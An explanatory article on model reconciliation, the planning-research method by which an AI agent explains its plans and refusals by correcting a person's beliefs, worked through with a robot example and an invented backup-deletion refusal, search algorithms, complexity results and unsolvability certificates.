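# Model Reconciliation as a Way to Explain AI Refusals and Disagreements

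## What model reconciliation is and how it applies to refusals

Model reconciliation is a way of explaining an AI agent's decisions to a person whose beliefs about the task differ from the agent's. The agent chooses corrections to the person's beliefs that would make its decision make sense to anyone who accepted them. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea in automated planning, the branch of AI that finds sequences of actions to reach a goal. The aim was for robots to be able to explain plans that looked odd to the people around them.

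A refusal can look odd for the same reason. Someone asks for something that seems easy and permitted, and the agent declines because the two are working from different facts or rules. The agent's explanation matters a great deal because it is all the person has to go on, whereas a strange plan at least produces a result to inspect afterwards.

### Planning models and explanation as soliloquy

A planning model describes a task in a form that a program can search. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, write it as a tuple ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩. F is a set of facts, each true or false at any moment, and a state is the set of facts that hold. A is the set of actions, I the initial state, and C the cost of each action. G is the goal, which names only the facts that the agent has to bring about and leaves the others free. An action has preconditions, which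 must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects: the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. If the preconditions of action a hold in state s, then performing a gives

new state = (s − facts that a makes false) ∪ facts that a makes true.

A plan is a sequence of actions leading from I to a state where G holds. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and it is optimal if no other plan has a lower cost. If no sequence of actions reaches G, the problem is unsolvable, which is the formal counterpart of many refusals.

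Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate the problem using Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before driving because otherwise it may topple. Its best plan for carrying a block from one place to another has four steps: pick up the block, tuck the arm, move, and put the block down. A person who doesn't know about the toppling expects three steps and sees the tuck as wasted effort. If the robot proves from its own model that no better plan exists, the proof is correct, but the person has no reason to accept it because a better plan does exist in their model. Chakraborti and colleagues call this kind of explanation a "soliloquy". It suits a developer who already knows the robot's internals, but they complain that much earlier work on explaining plans assumed it would help everyone else too.

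The proposed explanation gives the person a single correction, that the robot's arm must be tucked before it can move. Once the person adds that precondition, the three-step plan no longer works in their model, and the four-step plan becomes the optimal one. The two models still differ, because the person doesn't know that the robot must also crouch before it moves or that tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The explanation leaves out both facts because the plan makes sense without them.

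In general form, write M^R for the agent's model and M^H for what the person takes that model to be. Given a plan π that is optimal in M^R, a complete explanation is a set of updates E such that

cost of π in M^H + E = cost of the cheapest plan in M^H + E.

Each update adds or removes one initial fact, goal, precondition, effect or cost. Each must also agree with M^R, so the agent may not "correct" the person towards something that its own model does not contain. When the person has a particular alternative in mind (a "foil"), the test is weaker, because the plan only has to work in the updated model and cost less than the foil.

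The definition assumes a listener who reasons as well as the planner does. In *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) explain that a person may be puzzled because they have a different model, or because they have the right model but can't work out what follows from it. Model reconciliation addresses the first problem. The second calls for other kinds of help, such as a simplified version of the problem or a dialogue about particular steps. They also point out that the idea doesn't depend on planning notation, so the person's model could be a graph or a logic program.

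The requirement that plans be optimal is more open to doubt. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), which still builds on the 2017 framework, calls the need for optimal plans "generally questionable" and notes that optimal planning is undecidable for hybrid systems, which mix discrete actions with continuous quantities. Optimality hardly matters for many refusals, because there is no plan to defend and the explanation instead has to make the absence of a plan correct in the updated model.

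An agent can sometimes avoid explaining by doing what the person expects. Fetch, for example, could skip tucking its arm and risk a fall. A refusing agent would have to comply with the request, which it has already decided not to do.

### Whose model is whose

Three sets of beliefs are easy to confuse here. The agent's model, M^R, is what the agent uses to make decisions. The human's model of the agent, M^H, is what the person thinks M^R contains. The human's own view is what the person believes and wants. Notation varies, and later work, including *Human-Aware Planning Revisited* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati), uses M_h^R for the human's model of the agent and M^H for the person's own model.

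An explanation of this kind is meant to change only the human's model of the agent. Someone may learn that the agent treats a certain rule as binding and fully understand the refusal, but still think the rule is silly. In that case the explanation has succeeded, even though the disagreement remains.

The agent has no direct access to what the person thinks. As Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021) write in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, "there is, of course, no PDDL inside the human's head" (PDDL is the standard language for writing planning models). The agent works with an estimate, which is essentially a copy of its own decision problem with some entries changed. In *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, Chakraborti and colleagues explain that "why not?" questions arise because either the person is wrong about the agent or the agent is wrong about the person.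 The agent cannot see its own mistake directly. It can only notice that an explanation that should have worked did not, and then ask.

M^R may also be wrong. Sreedharan and colleagues state that it need not match the world and that the agent can base its explanations only on what it believes to be true. A robot with a faulty sensor can therefore give an explanation that accurately reflects its model but is false about the room, leaving a person who accepts it worse informed than before.

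### Cannot, must not, advise against

Roboticists were classifying reasons for refusal before the term "model reconciliation" existed. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, listed five conditions for accepting an order: the robot knows how to do the task, is physically able to do it, can do it now given its other goals, has a social role that obliges it to, and would break no norm by doing it. The robot can refuse if any condition isn't met. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, use ten cases to draw up a shorter list of reasons. Some refusals are based on facts (a robot cannot make a sandwich in a house without food), some on norms (an assistant will not send phishing emails), and some on efficiency (a cleaning robot leaves a spill because another robot is scheduled to clean that floor).

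Sorting refusals into "I cannot", "I must not" and "I advise against it" is useful for explaining them. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction among language models' refusals.

When an agent says it cannot do something, the person's model of the agent contains a plan for the request and the agent's own model does not. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that answers "why can't you…?" questions by looking for the difference between the two models. The system checks whether the robot's model includes that kind of object at all, whether the action is actually available (in which case there is nothing to explain), whether the robot currently detects such an object, and whether an unmet precondition blocks the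 action. If none of these explains the problem, it answers that the robot has not been trained for the action. For example, if the robot has failed to register the flask in its gripper and the user asks why it cannot pour into a mug, it may answer that it is not holding a container. The user can then contradict it, and the system overwrites the mistaken entry.

A single unmet precondition is easy to explain. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) observe in *Explainable Planning* that it is far harder to explain why no plan can reach a goal. A program may establish this by checking every possibility, but it is hard to turn that search into a short argument that a person can follow.

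"Must not" refusals come from a rule in the agent's model. The robot in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) has rules that forbid actions and rules that forbid states. Told to destroy a notebook, it replies that it cannot, "because destroy is forbidden action". Told to get "the vase" when one of two vases is fragile, it takes the order to mean the plastic one, because having fetched the fragile vase is a forbidden state. Both kinds of rule restrict what a plan may contain, so a planner finds no permitted plan whether a request is prohibited or impossible. The robot's use of "cannot" further blurs the difference.

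These refusals differ in what would change the answer. Food in the fridge would end the sandwich refusal, but a refusal based on a prohibition ends only with an exception or an override. In a demonstration by Briggs and Scheutz, a small humanoid robot at the edge of a surface refuses to walk forward because it is unsafe. The person corrects the robot by saying "I will catch you". This supplies an exception to the robot's rule about harm, and the robot walks.

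It is not settled who may override which refusals. Slavkovik and colleagues would let users override a refusal made on legal or ethical grounds if they understand the violation and accept liability for it, but not a refusal that protects bystanders. They are inconsistent about refusals that protect the users themselves. In their summary, they let users override these too, but they deny the override to a blind person whose robot guide dog refuses to step in front of a car.

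"Advise against" is closest to the original Fetch problem. Both models contain a plan for the request, but the agent's model also contains a better option. If the person did not know about that option, an ordinary update is enough. The case is harder when both know the options but weigh them differently. Fox and colleagues give the example of a plan that takes longer but costs less, where the choice depends on the relative value of time and money. An update can tell the person how the agent weighs time and money, but it gives the person no reason to weigh them the same way. "Correction" may be the wrong word when the dispute is about values.

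### The backup example

In an invented example, an office worker asks an AI agent to delete a backup file, B3, today. Deletion requires a second copy of the file, which either a copy service or a manual export can make. The service has to be running, and the export needs a licence and an unencrypted file. The worker and the agent both know these rules but disagree about four facts.

| Difference | Human's model of the agent (M^H) | Agent's model (M^R), correct in this case |
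|---|---|---|
| D1 | A second copy of B3 exists | There is no second copy |
| D2 | The copy service is running | The copy service is down |
| D3 | There is no export licence | There is an export licence |
| D4 | B3 is unencrypted | B3 is encrypted |

In M^H the request takes one step, because the second copy already exists. In M^R there is no second copy, so the deletion's precondition isn't met, and neither route can produce one. The service is down, and the export fails because the file is encrypted, even though the licence is in order. The agent has no action that restarts the service or decrypts the file, so no plan reaches the goal and the agent refuses. A soliloquy here might be a message that the planner found no solution, which is true but doesn't help someone who believes a second copy exists.

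This is a "cannot" refusal, though one could object that the need for a second copy is itself a rule, and that nothing physically stops the agent from erasing B3. But the worker already knows the rule, so repeating it would explain nothing. They lack the facts that make it apply here. If they hadn't known the rule, the refusal would have been closer to "must not", and the explanation should have included the rule.

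Three of the worker's four mistakes make the deletion look easier than it is. Correcting the fourth, D3, by telling the worker about the licence would make it look even easier. So a true update doesn't always help to explain the refusal, and an agent has to choose which true updates to give.

### Honest, minimal, checkable

An explanation of this refusal should state the reason accurately, make it easy to find, and give the worker a way to judge whether to believe it.

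In an honest explanation, every update should match the agent's model, as the 2017 definition requires, and the stated reason should be the one that produced the decision. Sreedharan and colleagues call the second property soundness. In their example, if a system refuses a loan for lack of collateral and the applicant then provides collateral, one expects the system to reverse its refusal. Similarly, if the agent says it won't delete B3 because there is no second copy, and a colleague then provides one, the agent should delete B3. Sreedharan and colleagues also warn against judging an explanation by the listener's satisfaction, because people can be content with a misleading explanation that tells them what they want to hear.

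A minimal explanation contains only the updates needed to explain the refusal. Listing all four differences would be honest, but the list would include a licence that blocks nothing. The number of updates roughly measures how hard an explanation is to understand. Chakraborti and colleagues note in their 2020 survey that the smallest explanation need not be unique, and that users value theoretically equivalent updates differently.

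The survey defines an explanation as something that lets the listener verify the decision for themselves. Here, the worker would check that the updates leave no route to deletion, and may also want to check that the updates are true. For refusals on grounds of feasibility, Slavkovik and colleagues ask for an "account", a trace of what the agent attempted and what it observed as a result. A log of a failed call to the copy service would quickly settle whether D2 is true, but it is much harder to establish from outside whether D2 had anything to do with the agent's decision.

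## Finding the smallest true explanation

The office worker and the agent disagree about four facts, so the agent could give any of 2⁴ = 16 sets of true updates, from none to all four. Only some of these sets explain the refusal. Chakraborti and colleagues treat the choice as a search problem and offer two algorithms. One finds the shortest explanation that works now, and the other finds the shortest one that will still work after the person learns more.

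### Models as sets of features

To compare two models, a program first uses the function Γ to turn each model M into a set Γ(M) with one entry per feature. The set contains "init-has-f" if fact f holds at the start, "goal-has-f" if f belongs to the goal, and further entries for each action's preconditions, effects and cost. The differences between two models are the entries that appear in only one of their sets.

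An update is then an edit to a single entry, always towards Γ(M^R). Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022), in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations*, write an explanation as a pair E = ⟨ε⁺, ε⁻⟩, where

ε⁺ ⊆ Γ(M^R) \ Γ(M^H) and ε⁻ ⊆ Γ(M^H) \ Γ(M^R).

Here ε⁺ contains things the person didn't know, ε⁻ contains things they wrongly believed, and the size of the explanation is |ε⁺| + |ε⁻|. In the backup example, D3 adds the fact that there is a licence. D1 removes the false belief that there is a second copy, D2 that the service is running, and D4 that the file is unencrypted.

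The 2017 definition is generous about what counts as an explanation. Any set of edits will do if it narrows the gap, in the person's model, between the cost of the agent's plan and the cost of the cheapest plan. Chakraborti and colleagues then set four requirements for a good one:

- Completeness: the gap closes entirely, so the person can find no better plan in the updated model.
- Conciseness: the explanation has few edits.
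- Monotonicity: the plan stays optimal in M^H + E′ for every set of true updates E′ that contains E, so nothing true that the person learns later can reopen the question.
- Computability: the agent can find the explanation in a reasonable time.

These requirements conflict. The easiest complete explanation to compute is the list of all differences, which is also the longest to read.

A refusal has no plan to defend, so E is complete if no sequence of permitted actions reaches the goal in M^H + E. *Planning Task Shielding* (Pozanco, Totis and colleagues, 2026) addresses the closely related problem of finding the fewest changes to a task's actions that make it unsolvable. The aim is to repair systems such as an approval workflow that can both approve and escalate the same application. Shielding may use any change that makes the task unsolvable, whereas an explaining agent may use only changes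 that are true in its own model. The agent can still always find a complete explanation, because the full list of differences turns the person's model into M^R, where the request is unsolvable.

### Four ways to explain the same decision

The crudest option is a plan patch, which lists every difference that concerns an action in the agent's plan. For Fetch, the robot that tucks its arm before driving, the patch lists all three differences, since they all concern tucking or moving. A plan patch can be too long and still incomplete, because a false belief about an action outside the agent's plan may make another plan look better. It is even less useful for a refusal, where there is no plan to patch. The agent could patch the plan that the worker expected, which is to delete B3 immediately, but this would give only D1, and the worker could reply that the copy service can make a second copy.

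A model patch lists every difference between the models. It is always complete and nothing can undo it, but it includes everything irrelevant too.

The minimally complete explanation (MCE) is the shortest complete explanation. Fetch's MCE is the single update that its arm must be tucked before it moves. But a later discovery can invalidate an MCE. If the person finds out that Fetch must also crouch before moving, but doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso, the plan will seem to be missing a step.

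The minimally monotonic explanation (MME) is the shortest one that no such discovery can undo. Chakraborti and colleagues give an MME for Fetch with two updates: tucking lowers the torso, and moving requires crouching. It leaves out the MCE's only update, that moving requires a tucked arm. Checking all eight subsets of Fetch's differences reveals a second MME of the same size, which combines the MCE's update with the one that tucking lowers the torso. An MCE is never larger than an MME, but it is not always part of the MME that the agent finds.

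The backup example is small enough to check in full.

| Updates the worker accepts | Route to deletion in the updated model | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Any set without D1 (8 sets) | Delete at once, because a second copy exists | Solvable |
| Any set with D1 but not D2 (4 sets) | Run the copy service, then delete | Solvable |
| D1, D2 | None: the service is down and there is no licence | Unsolvable |
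| D1, D2, D3 | Export the file, then delete | Solvable |
| D1, D2, D4 | None: the service is down, there is no licence and the file is encrypted | Unsolvable |
| D1, D2, D3, D4 | None: the service is down and the file is encrypted | Unsolvable |

Three of the 16 sets are complete. The MCE is {D1, D2}, meaning that there is no second copy (D1) and the copy service is down (D2). It works only because the worker still rules out a manual export for the wrong reason. They think there is no licence, when the actual obstacle is the encryption. If they then learn about the licence (D3), the export seems possible and the refusal looks wrong again. The MME is {D1, D2, D4}, which adds the encryption (D4), so the refusal still makes sense after the worker learns about the licence. Both updates in the MCE are true, but it leaves the worker believing that a licence would help, and omissions like this can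 do harm.

A proof by Pozanco and colleagues helps show when an agent has to worry about this problem. Adding a precondition, removing an effect that makes a fact true, or adding an effect that makes a fact false can never create a new plan. Neither can removing a fact from the initial state, as long as preconditions only require facts to be true. D1, D2 and D4 are restrictions of this kind, and only D3 can open a route. If every difference between the two models were a restriction, no later truth could make the request look feasible again, and any MCE would also be an MME. The problem arises when the person thinks the task is harder in some respect than it really is.

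### Searching from the person's side and from the agent's side

The MCE search starts from M^H. It keeps a queue of candidate models and repeatedly takes out the one with the fewest edits. If the agent's plan is optimal in that model, the search returns its edits as the explanation. If not, the search adds a new candidate to the queue for each edit still available, skipping models it has already examined. It checks every one-edit candidate before any two-edit candidate, and so on, so the first explanation it finds is also the smallest. Chakraborti and colleagues count all edits equally, but they note that the same algorithm works if edits are weighted differently.

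The program must solve a planning problem for every test, so the order of testing matters. Among candidates of the same size, it first tries edits to actions in either the agent's plan or the plan the person would currently expect, because an edit that affects neither plan can't change which one has the lower cost.

For a refusal, only the expected plan is available to guide the search, but it is a good guide. Pozanco and colleagues treat each plan the planner finds as a counterexample and consider only changes that would block it. In the backup example, the first plan found with the worker's model is to delete B3 immediately, and only D1 blocks it. With D1 added, the planner finds a new plan, to run the copy service and then delete B3, and only D2 blocks that. The third call to the planner finds no plan, so the search ends at {D1, D2} without ever considering the licence or the encryption.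 A blind search might have tested up to 11 sets: the empty set, four single updates and six pairs.

The MME search runs in the opposite direction, starting from M^R, as if the agent had told the person everything. It looks for the largest set of updates that the agent can withhold while the decision still makes sense, whichever of them the person later discovers. If the decision stops making sense when some set of updates is withheld, the search can discard every larger set that contains it, because the person might later learn all the other updates and be missing only that set. The MME consists of the updates left outside the largest set that the agent can withhold.

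In the backup example, the search first confirms that the request is unsolvable when the worker knows everything. It then tries withholding one update at a time. Without D1 the worker thinks there is a second copy, without D2 they think the service can make one, and without D4 they think the export will work. Only D3 can safely be left out. Every pair of updates includes D1, D2 or D4, so the search discards all the pairs and returns {D1, D2, D4} after testing five models. The discarded pairs include {D3, D4}, the two updates the agent withholds when it gives the MCE.

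### Explanation sizes and search times

Chakraborti and colleagues tested both searches on four problems in each of three standard planning domains: BlocksWorld (stacking blocks), Rover (planetary exploration) and Logistics (delivering packages). They created the "human" models by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the agent's model. The table gives the range over each domain's four problems, with sizes in updates and times in seconds.

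| Domain | Full difference | Plan patch | MCE | MME | MCE search time | MME search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 10 | 4–8 | 2–3 | 3–5 | 12–127 | 305–1,101 |
| Rover | 10 | 9–10 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 13–105 | 2,018–3,801 |
| Logistics | 5 | 5 | 4–5 | 4–5 | 71–100 | 9–14 |

In BlocksWorld and Rover, the agent could leave out most of what it knew and still justify its plan. In Logistics, even the MCE contained all or nearly all of the differences. The MME was no longer than the MCE in eight of the 12 problems, so protecting the listener against later surprises often didn't require a longer explanation. But in Rover, the MME search took at least about 20 times as long as the MCE search. In Logistics, the MME search was faster because withholding almost any single difference spoiled the plan, which left little to explore. Pruning clearly helped in BlocksWorld problems with ten differences,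 where the MME search examined between 32 and 128 of the 1,024 possible models.

Search time rises steeply with the number of differences. On one BlocksWorld problem, finding the MCE took 2.2 seconds with three differences and 48.4 seconds with ten. On another, it rose from 18.2 seconds to 109 with five differences, 600 with seven and 6,850 (almost two hours) with ten. Faster computers and planners would reduce these times, but growth this steep is impractical for an assistant that has to explain itself mid-conversation.

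Chakraborti and colleagues also tried replacing the optimality test with checks that need less computation. The agent's plan must work in the updated model, it must cost less than it did before the update (or the plan the person expected must have stopped working), and each of its actions must contribute something that a later action or the goal needs. This sometimes gave the right answer in less time. In two of the Logistics problems, it returned three updates where the true MCE had five, so those explanations can't have been complete.

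None of these tests involved people. The random deletions show how the algorithms behave, but people's real misunderstandings may well cluster around a few things that outsiders rarely know, such as Fetch's tendency to topple.

### Why the problem is hard

The growth in search time is not simply a fault of the algorithm. Sreedharan and colleagues considered the question "given two models, a plan and a number k, is there an explanation with exactly k updates?" and proved that it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems in a class called Σ₂ᵖ. The better-known class NP contains questions whose "yes" answers come with evidence that a computer can check quickly, as a completed sudoku does. Σ₂ᵖ lies one level higher and contains questions with two layers. In this case they are:

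there is a set E of k updates such that, for every sequence of actions shorter than the agent's plan, that sequence fails in M^H + E.

The agent's plan must also succeed in M^H + E, but that is easy to check. The "for every" layer makes the problem harder, because even with the right updates in hand, no quick general method is known for confirming that they leave no better plan. The proof shows that any explanation problem can be translated into a logical formula with these two layers, and that any such formula can be translated into an explanation problem where the updates correspond to the "there is" part and the rival plans to the "for every" part. This also suggests another way to find an MCE, by giving the formula to a specialised solver and trying k = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

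Planning itself belongs to PSPACE, a class thought to be harder still, which covers whatever a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Sreedharan and colleagues explain that it isn't quite fair to conclude from this that explaining a plan is easier than finding one, because the explainer already has the plan, and its length limits which rivals need checking. Finding a plan within a limit of that kind is only NP-complete, so explaining is the harder task unless several complexity classes that theorists believe to be distinct turn out to be the same.

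Refusals don't have this limit because there is no plan to compare against, so the explanation has to rule out routes of any length. Even when k = 0, deciding whether the refusal needs any explanation means checking whether the request is already unsolvable in the person's model, which is as hard as planning in general. In the worst case, then, explaining a refusal is probably harder than explaining a plan. The listener faces the same check when deciding whether to believe the agent. The worker can go through three routes in their head, but nobody can go through every possible sequence of steps in a large task. Subgoal explanations, which point to a step that any plan would need, are one response to this problem.

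### Decisions that are not plans

Many decisions that need explaining involve no plan, such as a judgement that a rule forbids something or that an applicant doesn't qualify. *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh, 2020) restates the problem in logic to cover such cases. The agent has a set of statements KB_a and the person has a set KB_h. Some conclusion φ follows from KB_a but not from KB_h. An explanation is a set of statements ε such that φ follows from KB_h and ε together, and the best explanation contains the fewest statements that are new to the person.

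The soliloquy corresponds here to what *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) calls a "monolithic explanation", a minimal set of the agent's own statements that entails φ. In the backup example, that set would include the deletion rules, which the worker already knows.

The algorithm by Vasileiou and colleagues collects "correction sets" rather than working through candidate explanations in order of size. A correction set is a group of the agent's statements that can't all be left out without losing the conclusion. Each round, the algorithm picks the smallest selection of statements that includes at least one from every correction set found so far. If φ now follows, the search ends. Otherwise, the failure reveals another correction set. For the refusal to delete B3, the search might start with nothing selected and show, in successive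 rounds, that D1, D2 and D4 are needed. The selection {D1, D2, D4} then passes the test.

This answer is the MME and not the MCE because the algorithm first deletes from KB_h any statements that conflict with KB_a. This removes all four of the worker's mistaken beliefs, including the belief that there is no licence, so the agent can no longer use that belief to rule out the export. In ordinary logic, adding a statement never cancels a conclusion that already follows, so later discoveries cannot overturn an explanation that adds only true statements to a person's true beliefs.

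Vasileiou and colleagues compared their method with the 2017 search on the same three domains, damaging the human's model in various ways. When they removed one precondition or one effect from every action, the two methods took about the same time. When they removed several of each, the 2017 search finished none of the 12 problems within 25 minutes, while their method solved them all in 0.2 to 136.5 seconds. Their method was occasionally slower, taking 125 seconds on one BlocksWorld problem that the older search solved in 9.5. They also tested it on logic problems unrelated to planning, where it solved 46 of 48 cases.

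Sreedharan and colleagues object that this is not quite the original problem. The logical definition lets the agent add statements to the person's beliefs but not remove any. The algorithm does remove some, but only when there is an outright contradiction. Suppose the person wrongly believes that an action has an extra effect, and the agent's plan never uses that action. The belief may contradict nothing in the agent's knowledge, yet it may still make a shorter plan seem possible to the person, and the algorithm cannot remove it. They also criticise the method for making the plan work in the person's model before making it optimal, because a correction that makes the plan work can also make a shorter plan possible, which then takes further corrections to rule out.

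### Choosing between equally small explanations

There may be several smallest explanations. Suppose that the copy service is out of storage as well as down, and that the worker knows neither fact. The agent can then combine D1 with either problem, and both pairs are MCEs. Because the pairs are the same size, a search could return either, but one may be more useful to the worker. If they hear only that the service is down, they may ask a colleague to restart it and then run into the storage problem.

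Zahedi, Olmo and colleagues (2019) found in *Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types in Model Reconciliation* that people preferred updates about the effects of actions to other updates that the theory treats as equivalent. The agent could favor such updates by a fixed amount in its search, but that adjustment would not reflect anything specific to copy services or storage.

Language models have the background knowledge that search lacks. In *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?*, Caglar, Belhaj and colleagues (2023) tested whether the models could pick out the more plausible of many logically acceptable edits. They made solvable tasks unsolvable by deleting a few initial facts, then asked the models for reasonable changes that would make the tasks solvable again. For a robot vacuum cleaner with a blocked path, it is reasonable to move a chair but not a wall. GPT-4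 working alone made the task solvable in 399 of 564 cases, and 136 of those solutions were reasonable. The older GPT-3.5 produced nine reasonable solutions in 484 cases.

Newer models do much better. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) measured how well different methods recovered the original versions of 12 planning domains into which earlier researchers had inserted random errors. Methods were rated by F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the needed edits and proposes few wrong ones. A search for the smallest repair satisfied every test plan but scored only 0.49, because its choice between repairs of equal size was arbitrary and the true repair was not always among the smallest. The best language model, GLM 5.2, scored 0.87 without seeing the test plans, but its repairs passed 82% of the tests on average and only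 6% in one domain. When the prompt included the test plans, the best pass rate of any model was 92%.

This suggests having a language model propose or rank updates and a conventional program check that each one agrees with M^R and that the updates together leave no route to the goal. The check matters more for explanations than for repairs, because a plausible update that isn't in the agent's model is a false explanation. There are also two reasons to be cautious about the score of 0.87. The language models rely on meaningful names for actions and facts, and Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher left out one domain whose names are deliberately misleading. Their benchmark also has a single correct answer, the undamaged domain, so it doesn't test whether a model can choose between two true reasons for a refusal by judging which will be more useful to a particular person.

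### Listeners who reason differently

Sreedharan and colleagues suggest relaxing the assumption that the person can plan as well as the agent by accepting an explanation if the agent's plan comes within some margin of the best plan in the updated model. They reason that the person wouldn't notice a small difference. This margin can't be applied to a refusal, because a refusal has no plan cost. One could instead assume a limit on the length of the plans the person is likely to think of, which would also bring the complexity back down to that of explaining plans.

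A worker who reasons less well will sometimes accept a shorter explanation. One who has forgotten that exports exist will accept {D1, D2}, even after hearing about the licence, because they don't see the route it opens. One who has also forgotten that the service can make copies needs only D1. For someone who has every relevant fact but can't see what follows, *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019) recommends adding information to the corrections about how the parts of the model fit together, such as which action makes another possible. A refusing agent might add to {D1, D2, D4} that the service and the export are the only two ways to make a second copy. The worker already knows this, so it doesn't count as an update, but it may be the most helpful part of the explanation.

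Sreedharan and colleagues call the number of updates only a "first approximation" of an explanation's complexity. Even the smallest explanation can be too long for a person to follow. In one of the logic problems that Vasileiou and colleagues solved, it had 708 clauses. The count also doesn't reflect how technical each update is. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that explaining at the wrong level of expertise can confuse people and overload them with information, and they have extended the method to listeners who have only a simplified version of the agent's model. People may not even try to be brief at first. When Sreedharan and colleagues asked participants to explain plans to a teammate, most listed all the differences unless told to keep it short.

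The order of the updates also matters. In *Reconciling Model Discrepancies in Human Robot Teams*, Zakershahrak and colleagues trained a system to predict which sequences of updates are easiest to follow. An important factor was how much each update changes the plan that the person expects. The backup refusal shows why this might be. If the agent begins with D1, the worker drops the plan to delete the file immediately and thinks of the copy service, and D2 then answers their next question. If the agent begins with D2, that the copy service is down, the worker still believes that a second copy exists and doesn't know why the service matters.

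## Explaining why a request cannot be met

A person who doubts a plan can follow it step by step and see whether it reaches the goal. A refusal is harder to check because the person would have to confirm that every possible plan fails, and the number of situations to consider grows exponentially with the size of the task description.

Ruling out a single step can be just as hard. Fox and colleagues point out that a step may be possible in itself but lead to a dead end, and the agent then has to explain why no later steps can reach the goal.

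The agent can explain why it can't meet a request by proving that no plan exists, by identifying a necessary subgoal that it can't reach, or by describing a change that would make the request possible.

### Proofs that a program can check

Planners sometimes have bugs, so a report that a task is unsolvable may be wrong. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, in *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning*, have the planner produce a certificate that a separate program can check. The certificate describes a set S of states with three properties:

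- S contains the initial state.
- S contains no goal state.
- No action leads from a state in S to a state outside it.

If a set of states S contains the starting state but no goal state, and no action leads out of S, then no plan can reach the goal. S is then a certificate that the problem is unsolvable. For example, in the puzzle Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box against an outer wall can slide along the wall but never come away from it. If the box's target is not along that wall, the states with the box against the wall form a certificate.

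In the backup example, S could be the set of states in which B3 still exists, is encrypted and has no second copy, and the copy service is down. The agent starts in such a state and has no action that leads out of S. Apart from B3's existence, the certificate uses exactly the facts in the MME (D1, D2 and D4).

A person could check this certificate in a minute, but certificates for larger tasks are data files meant for software. Eriksson and colleagues tested theirs with two versions of a planner. One version identified 212 tasks as unsolvable and produced certificates for 136 of them within 30 minutes each, and the checker confirmed 123 within its limit of four hours. The other identified 223 tasks and produced 191 certificates, of which the checker confirmed 155. The remaining certificates required too many computing resources to produce or check, but the checker found no invalid certificates.

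Certificates now cover more kinds of decisions. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, certify that no plan costs less than a given amount. Their certificates track both each state and the cost of reaching it. An agent that advises against a request could use one to prove that its own option has the lowest cost. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, certify unsolvability for tasks in which actions take time and can overlap. Their system first translates the task into another formalism. The certificate proves nothing about the original task if the translation is wrong, so they verified the translator as well as the checker.

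However, a certificate cannot show that the agent's model is true. It proves only that M^R contains no plan, so it will pass every check even if the copy service is actually running. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) argues that certificates are not enough to help people understand why a task is unsolvable. An organisation might still want a program to check the certificates for an agent's refusals while its staff read shorter explanations.

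### A subgoal that cannot be reached

People tend to break a long task into subgoals. Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019), in *Why Can't You Do That HAL?*, use this habit to produce shorter explanations. In one of their examples, a woman asks for a taxi for herself and three friends, and the booking system replies that it can't send just one. Any plan for carrying all four in one taxi includes the subgoal of having three people in it, which is impossible because a new city rule limits taxis to two. The explanation gives the rule and that subgoal.

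In planning research, a "landmark" is a condition that every plan must satisfy at some point. Programs can extract landmarks from a solvable task, but an unsolvable task has no plans, so every condition counts as a landmark and none is informative. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore simplify the task until it is solvable.

They simplify it by hiding facts. To hide a fact, the program deletes it from the initial state, the goal, and every action's preconditions and effects. If it hides the facts about which paths a rover can drive on, for example, the rover can drive anywhere. Every plan for the full task still works in the simplified version, and new plans may appear. Hiding facts can therefore make an unsolvable task solvable, but never the reverse. The method has three steps:

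1. Start from the simplest solvable versions of the task that the person might have in mind. Restore hidden facts until the task becomes unsolvable, choosing the facts that are cheapest to communicate. These are the facts the person needs to hear.
2. Go back to a slightly simpler version that still has plans, and extract its landmarks and the order in which plans must reach them.
3. Return to the unsolvable version and test the landmarks in order. Name the first one that the agent can't reach after the earlier ones. If it can reach them all, name the goal itself.

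The third step has to respect the order because an agent may be able to reach each subgoal separately but not one after another.

In the main example, a rover has to collect a rock sample and a soil sample and then return to its starting point. It reports that it can't, which confuses a mission controller whose map doesn't show that the ground near the rock is too rough to cross. The explanation needs to restore the missing information about which paths the rover can use and identify reaching the rock as the first subgoal the rover can't achieve.

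In the backup refusal, the agent can delete B3 immediately if the program hides whether there is a second copy, whether the service is running, whether there is a licence and whether B3 is encrypted. The task becomes unsolvable only once the program restores the facts about the second copy, the service and the encryption. If the program hides the encryption again, the plan becomes "export, then delete", which has a second copy as a landmark. The agent can't reach that landmark in the unsolvable version, so it can tell the worker that B3 needs a second copy before deletion, and that the agent can't make one because the service is down and the file is encrypted.

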